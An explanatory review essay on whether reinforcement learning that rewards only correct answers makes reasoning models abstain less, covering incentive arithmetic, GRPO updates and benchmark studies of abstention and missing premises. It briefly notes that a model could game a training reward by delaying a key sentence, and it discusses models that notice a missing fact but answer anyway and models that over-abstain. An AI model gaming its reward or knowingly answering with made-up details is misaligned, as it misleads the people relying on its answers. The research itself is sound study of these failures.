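# Does Reinforcement Learning on Correct Answers Teach Reasoning Models to Stop Saying "I Don't Know"?

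## Abstention and the correctness reward

A large language model abstains when it declines to give a definite answer. It may reply "I don't know", identify a fact missing from the question, or ask the user for that fact. Reasoning models, which write out their working before the final answer, do much better than earlier models at mathematics and programming, but several studies since 2025 report that they also answer questions on which they should abstain. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, which many reasoning models go through. Under this reward, a justified "I don't know" gets the same score as a wrong answer. The case against the reward rests partly on this arithmetic and partly on a guess about how training carries over to new questions, which is much less certain.

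### Two questions that call for abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test of abstention that draws on 20 datasets, gives the example of an owner whose dog has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram of body weight. The owner asks how much to give the dog but does not mention its weight. A 10 kg dog would need 50 mg and a 30 kg dog 150 mg, so even a vet could not answer the question as posed. Questions like this are unanswerable, as are questions that rest on a false premise.

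A model may also need to abstain when a question is well formed and has an answer, but the model cannot supply it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's date of birth and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. The answer is unknown to DeepSeek-V3, although another model, or the same model with a search engine, might get it right.

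Abstaining on the two questions takes different skills. The prompt contains everything a model needs to abstain on the dog question. The model has to compare the facts supplied with those the calculation requires. For the birthday question, the model has to judge how reliable its own recall is. It can't tell from the wording, because large models rarely get the same question wrong when it asks about Einstein. More knowledge lets a model answer some questions it previously couldn't, but it can't supply the facts missing from the dog question.

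Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention as any response that refrains from directly answering, including one that expresses uncertainty or answers only part of the question. They sort their questions into six scenarios: questions with no agreed answer, false premises, events later than the model's training data, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Their label for the first scenario, "answer unknown", can be confusing because it covers questions nobody can answer, rather than questions whose answers the model doesn't know. Abstention is also different from turning down a request for safety reasons, such as a request for help with a weapon, where the model may well have the answer. Researchers usually call that refusal, though some papers also use "refusal rate" for the abstention rate, which is the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstains.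 A model can get a high abstention rate by answering nothing, so studies also need to check for over-abstention, which is abstaining on questions the model could have answered correctly.

### How developers make a reasoning model

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In supervised finetuning, they train the base model on example responses so that it follows instructions. In preference training, people or other models then compare responses, and the training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. A model that has been through these stages but hasn't been trained to reason at length is called an instruct model.

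Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a more recent addition to the pipeline that Kirichenko and colleagues describe. Researchers also call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) or reinforcement finetuning. The model generates responses to a question, usually in mathematics or programming, and a checker scores each final answer. Training then makes the high-scoring responses more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else.

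A model may already abstain some of the time before reinforcement learning on correct answers begins. Its supervised examples may have included "I don't know", and raters may have preferred a candid reply to an invented one. The question is then how reinforcement learning changes a habit that earlier training taught, well or badly.

Developers can also make a reasoning model by distillation, which involves no reward. They train one model to imitate another's written reasoning, as in supervised finetuning. DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B is a Llama instruct model trained this way on the output of R1, a larger reasoning model. If such a model abstains too little, the binary reward cannot be the direct cause. The teacher's reward may still matter indirectly, through the traces the teacher wrote, but the selection of those traces matters too. This is relevant to the evidence because the best-known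 figures from *AbstentionBench* compare models finetuned this way with instruct models.

### Why a binary reward never favours abstaining

Suppose a model's best guess has probability *p* of being correct. Under a binary reward, the guess earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. A blind choice among four options earns 0.25 on average. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of guessing a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right and so earns about 0.003 on average. Even that small reward is more than the model would get for abstaining.

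Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never optimal when a grader gives each response either 1 or 0 and gives every abstention 0. The result applies to any question with a finite set of plausible responses, whatever the test-taker believes about which one is correct. Some response must earn a 1, so the probabilities that the individual responses are correct add up to at least 1. At least one response therefore has a positive expected score, while every abstention has an expected score of 0.

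The proof works only if some definite answer counts as correct, as one does for the birthday question. The dog question does not meet this condition. If no dose is correct, every dose earns 0, the same reward as "I don't know." The theorem therefore covers questions whose answers exist but are unknown, but it does not cover unanswerable questions, which much of the published evidence is about.

Kalai and colleagues focused more on evaluations than on training rewards. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its wording could place an abstention below a fair response that contains factual errors. A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how this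 kind of grading affects a ranking. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini ranked above GPT-5-mini by accuracy, with 20.6% right to GPT-5-mini's 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got only 20.8% wrong because it abstained on most of the rest. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining rather than from knowing less. When the prompt told both models that only correct answers would earn credit and that they should guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8%, slightly ahead of o4-mini at 20.2%.

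OpenAI concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements. Kalai and colleagues propose that evaluations influence models through developers, who choose data, architectures and algorithms with benchmark scores in mind. That is plausible, but a survey of grading rules cannot establish how strong the effect is. Outcome-based reinforcement learning uses the same grading rule directly as the training signal, so one can trace its effect through a single update.

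### One update, step by step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for this stage. It samples a group of responses to one question and scores each one. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers that of responses with a negative one. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) applies GRPO to abstention, using a version that also limits how much one update can change a response's probability and penalizes drift from a reference model.

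If a group of eight responses has two correct answers, five wrong answers and one "I don't know", its average binary reward is 2/8, or 0.25.

| Response | Number | Reward | Advantage of each | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 2 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.50 |
| Wrong answer | 5 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The seven attempts have a total advantage of +0.25, an average of about +0.04, while the abstention has an advantage of −0.25. Training therefore shifts probability from abstaining to attempting an answer.

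"I don't know" and a wrong answer both get an advantage of −0.25 here, so the update makes both less likely. But a tendency to commit to a number contributes to the two correct responses as well as the five wrong ones, while a tendency to abstain never contributes to a response that earns a reward. Counting correct, wrong and abstaining responses separately, as *TIAR* (2026) does in its work on teaching abstention, shows that the advantage of an abstention is always minus the share of correct responses in the group, so it can be zero but never positive.

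*EchoSpec* (2026), a paper on training search agents, notes that standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation. In the example, this turns +0.75 into +1.73 and −0.25 into −0.58, so the advantages grow but keep their signs. The form of GRPO in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) averages over the length of each response, so when an abstention is much shorter than an attempt, its negative advantage is spread over fewer words and has a larger effect on each.

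*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) applies the incentive argument to GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and concludes that declining to answer receives no reward signal. Declining does earn zero reward, but the paper understates how that zero affects training. When an abstention is in the same group as a correct answer, GRPO gives it a negative advantage, which discourages the model from abstaining.

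This can happen only if the model abstains during training, and often it hardly does. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct abstained on 2% of 500 held-out GSM8K problems before any reinforcement learning, even though the prompt offered "I don't know" as an option. Training with a small penalty for errors left the rate at 1 to 3%. If each response had an independent 2% chance of being an abstention, about 85% of groups of eight would contain none, so the attempts in those groups would be compared only with one another.

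### Where the signal runs out

The algebra of expected reward holds for any *p* above zero. But GRPO works with samples, and when *p* is small, most groups of samples provide nothing to learn from. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times with a 5% chance of success each time. The probability that all eight attempts fail is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. Every reward in such a group is 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. *JURY-RL* (2026), a paper on training without labelled answers, describes the result as a vanishing gradient, which stalls the update. All eight attempts fail in only about 10% of groups when the chance of success is 25%, but in about 98% when the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

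Direct pressure against abstaining is therefore weakest on the questions where abstaining makes most sense. When a group contains one "I don't know" and seven attempts, the abstention's average advantage (before any division by the standard deviation) is about −0.44 if each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and about −0.04 if the chance is 5%. Much of the abstention that the reward directly removes is on questions the model can often solve, and a good part of that is over-abstention, which developers would want to reduce. A small push may still add up over many updates, and an occasional lucky guess does get reinforced. But the theorem describes the best policy for a test-taker who maximizes expected score, and a training run need not arrive at that policy. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) raises the same kind of objection to scoring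 that penalizes errors, the remedy that Kalai and colleagues favour, and describes its results on training dynamics as a caveat to their programme.

### From answerable questions to unanswerable ones

A larger gap in the argument is that standard training sets for outcome-based reinforcement learning contain only answerable questions, since the checker needs a correct answer to check against. GSM8K's training split has 7,473 problems, each with a numeric answer. Kirichenko and colleagues note that work on reasoning models has concentrated on narrow domains with clear answers, and they suspect that open datasets for the earlier finetuning stages also have few questions with missing context. A model trained this way never sees the dog question or anything like it. No update ever raises or lowers the probability of abstaining on such questions, and if one did, the binary reward would favor neither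 change.

Any effect on unanswerable questions must therefore come from generalization. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) proposes that the reward implicitly favours definite answers, that abstention is rare in the data or goes unrewarded, and that the model therefore carries the habit of answering over to questions it should decline. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* likewise assumes that a model trained to produce numbers will keep producing them when declining would be correct. This is a reasonable conjecture, but it does not follow from the arithmetic. The model might instead learn only to finish with a number when the prompt looks like a school problem, and respond to the dog owner as before. It might even get better at abstaining, because a model that is better at tracking what a calculation requires should be more likely to notice that the dog's weight is missing.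 Kirichenko and colleagues say that one might have expected this improvement from reasoning models.

The incentive argument is not enough to determine which of these outcomes occurs. Finding out requires testing a single model on unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning, with no distillation in between.

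## Abstention measured before and after reasoning training

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Linxin Song, Taiwei Shi and Jieyu Zhao trained four models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, without distillation, and measured how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions before and after. All four abstained less afterwards. This is the most direct evidence that a reward for correct answers can affect behaviour on unanswerable questions. But the models rarely abstained even before the training, which limits how much the reward could have reduced abstention.

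### Training four models on mathematics

Song and colleagues trained the base models Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the instruct models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The training problems came from DeepScaleR, a collection of 40,307 problems drawn largely from mathematics competitions, of which 300 were set aside for evaluation. Every problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but the reward was binary and standard training never rewarded a model for abstaining.

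Each run used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO adapts, for 200 training steps. Instead of the group's average reward, PPO uses a prediction of the model's reward from a second network, the critic. If the critic predicts that the model will solve a problem 30% of the time, an abstention gets an advantage of roughly −0.3. PPO therefore discourages abstention much as GRPO does, but it doesn't require a correct answer in the same group.

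Song and colleagues measured abstention on three sets of unanswerable questions. They took 600 problems from UMWP, a human-labelled set of math word problems, and 1,032 factual questions from SelfAware, such as where all aliens are located. They also built their own set, Synthetic Unanswerable Math (SUM), and checked 246 of its problems by hand to use as a test.

To make SUM, they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite DeepScaleR problems in one of five ways, which their instructions to the model illustrate with simpler examples:

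- Delete a key fact. Parents pledge money for each kilometre their daughter runs, but the problem no longer gives the length of the race.
- Make a key fact vague. A girl has "more than 20" white pebbles instead of 20.
- Make a condition impossible. A machine produces 30 cans every 0 minutes.
- Ask about something that isn't there. Three children share some marbles, and the problem asks how many a fourth child has.
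- Remove the question. After describing the ages of two sisters, the problem ends with "How?"

o3-mini chose whichever method suited the problem, and could decline to change a problem that didn't lend itself to any of them.

The paper's text gives abstention rates from both before and after training for only one model on one test set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate on UMWP fell from 30% to 8%, or from about 180 of the 600 problems to about 48. After training, eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set had rates between 0% and 9%. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which abstained on 16% of the SelfAware questions.

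### How far the rates fell

According to the abstract of *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, standard training could reduce abstention rates by more than 80%, and the claim remained when the paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP in November 2025. The abstention rate on UMWP fell by 73%, so the larger reductions must come from other models or test sets. These percentages can be misleading because the starting rates were so low. Before reinforcement learning, all four models had average abstention rates between 0 and 0.2 on the unanswerable sets, so most of the failure to abstain was already there. A fall from 0.05 to 0.01 is an 80% reduction, but it changes the response to only four questions in a hundred.

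The scoring rule makes the starting rates harder to interpret. Only the exact phrase "I don't know" in the final-answer box counted as abstaining, so a model that pointed out that the length of the race was missing scored the same as one that made up a length. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025), which trains models to abstain with a fixed word, uses a model judge for evaluation on the grounds that exact matching would unfairly penalize baseline models that express uncertainty in their own words. The rates that Song and colleagues measured before training may therefore be too low, especially for the two base models, which had not been trained to follow formatting instructions. The rates after training may also be too low, so it's hard to say whether the rule exaggerates the fall or hides part of it.

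Later papers often state the finding more broadly than one experiment allows. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites Song and colleagues when it says that refusal rates "often collapse" after such training. *KARL* (2026) cites them when it says that standard training of this kind makes abstention less likely, but neither citation is a replication.

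### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with SUM problems, on which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The reward on answerable problems stayed the same. The table compares each model after standard training and after training on the mixture.

| Model | UMWP abstention, standard / mixed | SelfAware abstention, standard / mixed | SUM abstention, standard / mixed | GSM8K accuracy, standard / mixed |
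|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 / 0.81 | 0.01 / 0.94 | 0.01 / 0.73 | 0.90 / 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.08 / 0.85 | 0.09 / 0.99 | 0.02 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.00 / 0.79 | 0.01 / 0.70 | 0.00 / 0.75 | 0.83 / 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.00 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.80 / 0.80 |

Three of the models went from almost never abstaining to abstaining on most unanswerable questions. The smallest model needed a larger share of SUM problems. Its average abstention rate stayed near 0.15 when they made up 10% of the data and rose to about 0.9 at 30%. Replacing 1% of the data had little effect on any model's abstention rate.

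Accuracy on answerable problems usually fell as the share of SUM problems in the training data grew. Qwen2.5-7B averaged about 0.55 when the data contained no SUM problems and 0.45 when they made up half of it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 0.36 to 0.25, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stayed between 0.50 and 0.53.

The reward could explain this drop in accuracy. Suppose a model cannot tell whether a problem is unanswerable, and that a share *q* of the training problems are. Saying "I don't know" earns an average reward of *q*. Attempting an answer earns (1 − *q*)*p*, where *p* is the chance of solving the problem if it has an answer. The model therefore earns more by abstaining on hard problems, where *p* is below *q*/(1 − *q*). That threshold is 11% when *q* is 10%, 43% when it is 30%, and 100% when it is 50%. A model that reliably recognizes unanswerable problems faces no such trade-off. With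 10% SUM problems, Qwen2.5-7B lost 8 points on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and only 2 on the easier GSM8K. That fits this explanation, though AMC23 has just 40 problems.

Some of the SUM problems also rewarded the wrong response. Two of the authors reviewed samples of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and judged about 87% of them correct, with only moderate agreement between the two reviewers. If a supposedly unanswerable problem still has an answer, the model receives a reward of 1 for abstaining and 0 for solving it. When SUM problems make up 10% of the training data, this could affect roughly 1.3% of the data. The 246 test problems had passed a human check.

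The SelfAware results need more caution than the mathematical ones. Song and colleagues used only the dataset's unanswerable questions and left out those with known answers, so the 0.99 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could reflect a strong tendency to over-abstain. This weakens their interpretation that the models learned to recognize the limits of their own knowledge. None of the three test sets covers questions that have answers the model doesn't know. The incentive argument applies directly to those questions, and in a separate experiment, a binary reward reduced abstention on them to zero.

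A newer study supports the result of the mixing experiment. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) trained four existing reasoning models with GRPO on data that was about 60% unanswerable. One version of their reward depended only on accuracy and counted abstention as correct on an unanswerable question. A model judge accepted abstentions in any wording, rather than requiring an exact phrase. For the models with about 4 billion parameters, this training raised the abstention rate from 0.46 to 0.73 on subjective and false-premise questions and from 0.69 to 0.85 on the other kinds in their *AbstentionBench* sample. Accuracy on the corresponding answerable questions fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and from 0.72 to 0.69, respectively. Reinforcement learning can thus raise abstention even with a reward of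 1 or 0, as long as the training data includes questions where abstaining is rewarded with a 1.

### The 24% drop on *AbstentionBench*

The most cited figure comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., NeurIPS 2025). The benchmark covers far more than mathematics and has over 35,000 unanswerable questions, plus answerable ones to detect models that abstain too often. For three of its 20 datasets, the researchers made ordinary exam questions unanswerable by deleting everything before the final sentence. One such question is how fast the top of a ladder is sliding down a wall when it is 3 metres above the ground, without the ladder's length or the speed of its base.

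Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that the benchmark labels questions only as answerable or unanswerable, so a very hard mathematics problem counts as answerable even if it is beyond the model being tested. A justified "I don't know" on that problem counts as over-abstention.

A small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each response abstains, which avoids relying on exact phrases. The judge agreed with human labels on 88% of a test sample, but that sample contained only answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, so its accuracy on reasoning models is less certain. The judge's prompt also reveals whether the question calls for abstention, which could influence close decisions.

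Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruct models they were trained from. The average abstention rate fell from 0.66 for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 for DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 0.71 for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to 0.43 for s1.1 32B. The average drop is 24 percentage points, which appears in the abstract as "24%". Relative to the starting rates, the average drop is about 35%. Accuracy on answerable questions rose in both pairs.

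R1 Distill and s1.1 are both distilled models, so their training involved no reward for correct answers. The comparison holds the original model constant, so it is good evidence that this kind of reasoning training reduced abstention, but it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning.

The test procedure may have widened the gap. Kirichenko and colleagues let the reasoning models use up to about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for reasoning, then inserted the words "Final Answer" to prompt a response. That cue could push a model towards a definite answer, particularly since uncertainty appeared more often in the reasoning traces than in the final answers.

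Tsvilodub and colleagues found a similar pattern without forcing a final answer. They compared reasoning and instruct versions from six families, including Qwen3, Olmo 3.1 and Phi-4-mini, on samples from *AbstentionBench* and QuestBench, which includes school mathematics problems with one necessary value removed. Their prompt warned that information might be missing. The reasoning models all did worse at abstaining than at answering, whereas the instruct models as a group did better at abstaining, a result driven by four of the six pairs. The gap between answering and abstaining can also widen because a model answers better, so it overstates the loss of abstention if accuracy also rose. Like the *AbstentionBench* pairs, these comparisons don't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other differences in training between the two versions.

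### What happened at each stage of Tülu 3

Kirichenko and colleagues could measure each training stage separately for Tülu 3, an open family of models built on Llama 3.1, because its developers released a checkpoint after each one. The reinforcement learning stage used PPO with verifiable rewards for mathematics and instruction following. The table shows the average changes at each stage alongside the two distilled models.

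| Training step | Abstention rate before / after | Accuracy before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to R1 Distill | 0.66 / 0.46 | 0.78 / 0.81 |
| Distillation, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct to s1.1 | 0.71 / 0.43 | 0.75 / 0.80 |
| Tülu 3 8B, supervised finetuning | 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.42 / 0.65 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training | 0.43 / 0.53 | 0.65 / 0.74 |
| Tülu 3 8B, reinforcement learning | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.74 / 0.75 |
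| Tülu 3 70B, supervised finetuning | 0.49 / 0.57 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Tülu 3 70B, preference training | 0.57 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Tülu 3 70B, reinforcement learning | 0.67 / 0.66 | 0.79 / 0.79 |

Abstention fell during the reinforcement learning stage, as the incentive argument predicts, but only by 2 points in the 8B model and 1 point in the 70B model, compared with 20 and 28 points during distillation. With one training run per size, differences this small could be partly chance. Heavier reinforcement learning might also have a larger effect, since accuracy hardly changed at this stage either.

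For questions with missing context, like the one about the dog's medicine, the largest loss came earlier, when supervised finetuning sharply reduced the 8B model's abstention. Later post-training raised its average abstention over the whole benchmark. Kirichenko and colleagues tentatively attribute the drop to the shortage of such questions in finetuning data. However, Tülu's training data included part of CoCoNot, one of the collections in the benchmark, which may have raised its scores on similar questions.

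Changing a small part of the supervised finetuning data can affect how often a model abstains before any reinforcement learning takes place. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated which finetuning examples most affect abstention, selected 2.5% of the dataset on that basis, and rewrote only the responses. Across four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, replacing those responses with abstentions raised the abstention rate, and replacing them with direct answers lowered it. Each model started from the same base and saw the examples in the same order as its unmodified counterpart.

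### Longer reasoning and a different prompt

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long models reasoned, without retraining them. They capped s1.1's reasoning at 512, 768, 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, s1.1 became more accurate, but its abstention got worse on UMWP and did not improve on unanswerable GSM8K problems. R1 Distill also generally became more accurate and abstained less on the science and harder mathematics questions. On UMWP and GSM8K, it often stopped reasoning before 512 tokens, so raising the limit made little difference.

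The results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. On unanswerable questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, its abstention rate was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60 at high. Arora and colleagues count 80 questions in this dataset, but each unanswerable question has an answerable original, so o1 should abstain on only about 40. The difference between low and medium effort is therefore about six questions. On GSM8K the rate stayed at 0.95 or 0.96, and on the mathematics questions from MMLU, a general exam benchmark, it fell from 0.71 to 0.68 as effort increased.

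o1 also complicates the idea that reasoning models abstain less in general. Its average rate across the benchmark was 0.66, the same as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and far above the two distilled models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, but without an instruct version of the same model, there is no way to tell whether that training lowered its abstention rate from something higher.

Both instruct and reasoning models abstained more when given a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's question. The prompt told them to say "I don't know" rather than guess when the evidence was insufficient, and to ask for clarification when a question was underspecified or rested on a false assumption. Over-abstention did not increase significantly. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that a prompt can fix a model's underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty, but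 the improvement suggests that some of the failure to abstain comes from default behaviour. Such instructions may work less well after training that has taught a model to ignore them. Song and colleagues trained models with prompts that all invited them to say "I don't know", but never rewarded them for saying it. After 200 steps, the models almost never said it.

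## Noticing a missing premise and answering anyway

A model that answers an unanswerable question may have overlooked the missing fact, or it may have noticed in its reasoning trace that the fact was missing and answered anyway. Abstention rates don't distinguish between these failures, so several research groups have examined the traces. They find both problems but differ on which is more common. Most of these studies test or retrain existing reasoning models, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but they help identify what goes wrong between question and answer.

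### Mathematics problems with one fact removed

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) say a problem has a missing premise if it would have exactly one valid answer with that premise but has none, or more than one, without it. The dog's weight meets this definition, but its name would not.

They built four sets of such questions:

- MiP-Formula has 50 generated expressions with undefined variables, such as ln(*a* + *b*).
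- MiP-SVAMP has 300 elementary word problems, each followed by a question from a different problem. One describes a boy's cookies and then asks how many pencils "she" has.
- MiP-GSM8K has 582 GSM8K problems, each without one of its numerical conditions.
- MiP-MATH has 58 competition problems from which the researchers removed a premise by hand.

The models had no system prompt, so these results show what they do by default, without being invited to abstain. GPT-4o read the last two paragraphs of each response and judged whether the model had abstained. The table gives results for MiP-GSM8K.

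| Model | Average tokens, premise missing | Average tokens, question intact | Abstention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 219 | 246 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 202 | 212 | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,246 | 1,226 | 16.5% |
| R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 2,302 | 519 | 24.6% |
| o3-mini | 1,516 | 384 | 23.7% |
| o1 | 838 | 348 | 55.7% |

R1 wrote more than twice as much when a premise was missing, yet it abstained far less often than Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. These are very different models, so training is not the only possible reason. s1.1 is a closer comparison because it was built from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by distillation. It wrote 5,024 tokens on average and abstained on 16.0% of the questions. Here too, the matched pair shows an effect of distillation rather than of reinforcement learning.

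o1 is an exception. It abstained more often on MiP-GSM8K than any of the instruct models, even though it also wrote more than twice as much as usual. The type of question matters as well. R1 abstained on 84.3% of the mismatched MiP-SVAMP problems, where the flaw is obvious, but on only 6% of the formulas. The formulas seem to invite reasoning models to treat them as puzzles. When asked for the value of ((γ)) + Ξ, s1.1 considered dozens of interpretations and settled on 63, because the two letters stand for 3 and 60 in Greek numerals.

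### How often models notice

Fan and colleagues also had GPT-4o read the traces one paragraph at a time, looking for any suspicion that the question left out a condition the answer depended on. R1 expressed this suspicion in 95.5% of its MiP-GSM8K traces, on average by the second paragraph, and s1.1 did so in all of its traces, but both models kept reasoning. R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" and "might" about 45 times per response, compared with about four when the question was intact. One problem asks for the original price of a book that Kyle bought for $19.50. R1 wrote that it couldn't determine the price without knowing the discount, then started looking for a typical discount to assume.

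Fan and colleagues conclude that reasoning models can tell that a question is unsolvable but do not "dare" to abstain. However, they count even a single passing doubt as suspicion, and GPT-4o's judgements were unstable enough that they repeated each one three times. They also measured suspicion only on questions with a missing premise, so their figures don't show how often the models express the same doubts about intact questions.

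A stricter test gives much lower figures. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (May 2026) used a judge model to decide, from the whole response, whether the reasoning model had detected the missing conditions. The judge matched human labels on about 96% of 300 responses. The questions came from the datasets of Fan and colleagues and from four parts of *AbstentionBench*, including history and medical diagnosis. R1 Distill Qwen 14B detected the problem in 45.3% of cases and abstained in 18.6%. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the figures were 52.9% and 21.1%.

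Out of 100 unanswerable questions, R1 Distill Qwen 14B missed the problem in about 55 and noticed it but still answered in about 27. For the Qwen model, the figures were 47 and 32. Both models made more errors by missing the problem than by noticing it and answering anyway, although the second kind was also common. The broader range of subjects may explain part of the difference from the earlier study, since a missing number in a school problem is probably easier to spot than a missing test result in a medical case.

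### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Some models neither abstain nor answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinated answers, in which the model makes up a missing detail, from "cognitive fixation", in which it is still reasoning when it reaches a 10,000-token limit. The paper's prompt told models not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know", with a reason, if a problem was unsolvable.

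On 284 unanswerable problems from the SUM dataset, R1 Distill Llama 8B abstained on 17%, hallucinated an answer to 28% and failed to finish on 55%. Qwen3-8B abstained on 47%, hallucinated on 17% and failed to finish on 36%. A model can therefore have a low abstention rate partly because many of its responses never reach an answer, and a learned habit of finishing with an answer can't explain those responses.

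Qwen3-14B did better, abstaining on 54% of the SUM problems and 82% of a sample from UMWP. Training a model to reason at length evidently doesn't always reduce abstention to the near-zero rates Song and colleagues measured.

To test whether models could recognize the problem while reasoning, Liu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning traces of failed responses. For unfinished responses, they stopped the trace at each "wait" and asked the model to answer immediately. In more than half of these cases, the model replied "I don't know" at one of the stopping points. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the correct reason, but asking this revealed that something was wrong with the question.

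The researchers also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning progressed, and most were over 80% accurate by the end, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the activations contain information about answerability, but not that the model uses it. The probes could also be detecting signs of the rewriting that made the SUM problems unanswerable, or doubts the model had already written down.

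Liu and colleagues then used the probes to intervene during reasoning. After each segment, a probe estimates the probability that the question is unanswerable. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system inserts text telling the model that information may be missing and that it must say "I don't know" if its reasoning depends on an unspecified value. The system can also end the reasoning early. With this method, Qwen3-14B's abstention rate rose from 54% to 78% on SUM and from 82% to 93% on UMWP, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points on each.

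Cutting the reasoning short worked less well without the instruction. For R1 Distill Qwen 7B, it reduced unfinished responses on SUM from 54% to 21% and raised abstention from 21% to 44%, but hallucinated answers also rose, from 25% to 35%. With both, the model abstained on 74% of the problems and hallucinated answers to 15%.

### Rewarding a model for stopping

People don't seem to need extra time to recognize that a question is unanswerable. Tsvilodub and colleagues, who also compared reasoning and instruct models, tested 126 people and analysed responses from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each person judged six questions from a pool of 24 as "answerable" or "not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained what was missing. Participants identified unanswerable questions at a rate well above chance and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones.

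All the reasoning models in the study abstained less reliably than these participants. The models' reasoning traces were at least as long for unanswerable questions as for answerable ones, and probably longer. The comparison with participants isn't quite even, because participants saw an example of each kind of question and had to choose a category before typing anything. The models were prompted to check whether they had enough information, but they could still go straight to an answer.

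A judge model found that the traces identified the missing information within roughly their first quarter. Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore designed a reward, called SURE, that penalizes reasoning beyond that point:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5*a* − 0.5(*n* − *k*)/*n*

Here *a* is 1 for a correct response, including a correct abstention, and 0 otherwise. The trace has *n* sentences, and sentence *k* is the first to identify missing information. If a model identifies the missing information in sentence 10 and correctly abstains after 40 sentences, its reward is 0.625. If it stops after sentence 12 instead, its reward is about 0.92. A model could also raise its reward by delaying the sentence that mentions the missing information, but the researchers found that this sentence stayed in about the same place in the smaller models and moved earlier in the 8B model.

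They trained four reasoning models with this reward using GRPO. The abstract reports an average improvement in abstention of 14.7%, while the results section gives an increase of 0.175 in the abstention rate. Traces became 44% shorter on average, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by 0.03. A reward with a simple length penalty shortened traces much more but reduced accuracy by 0.09.

The accuracy-only version of the reward also made the models abstain more often, but it barely shortened their reasoning on unanswerable questions, from an average of 1,261 tokens to 1,170.

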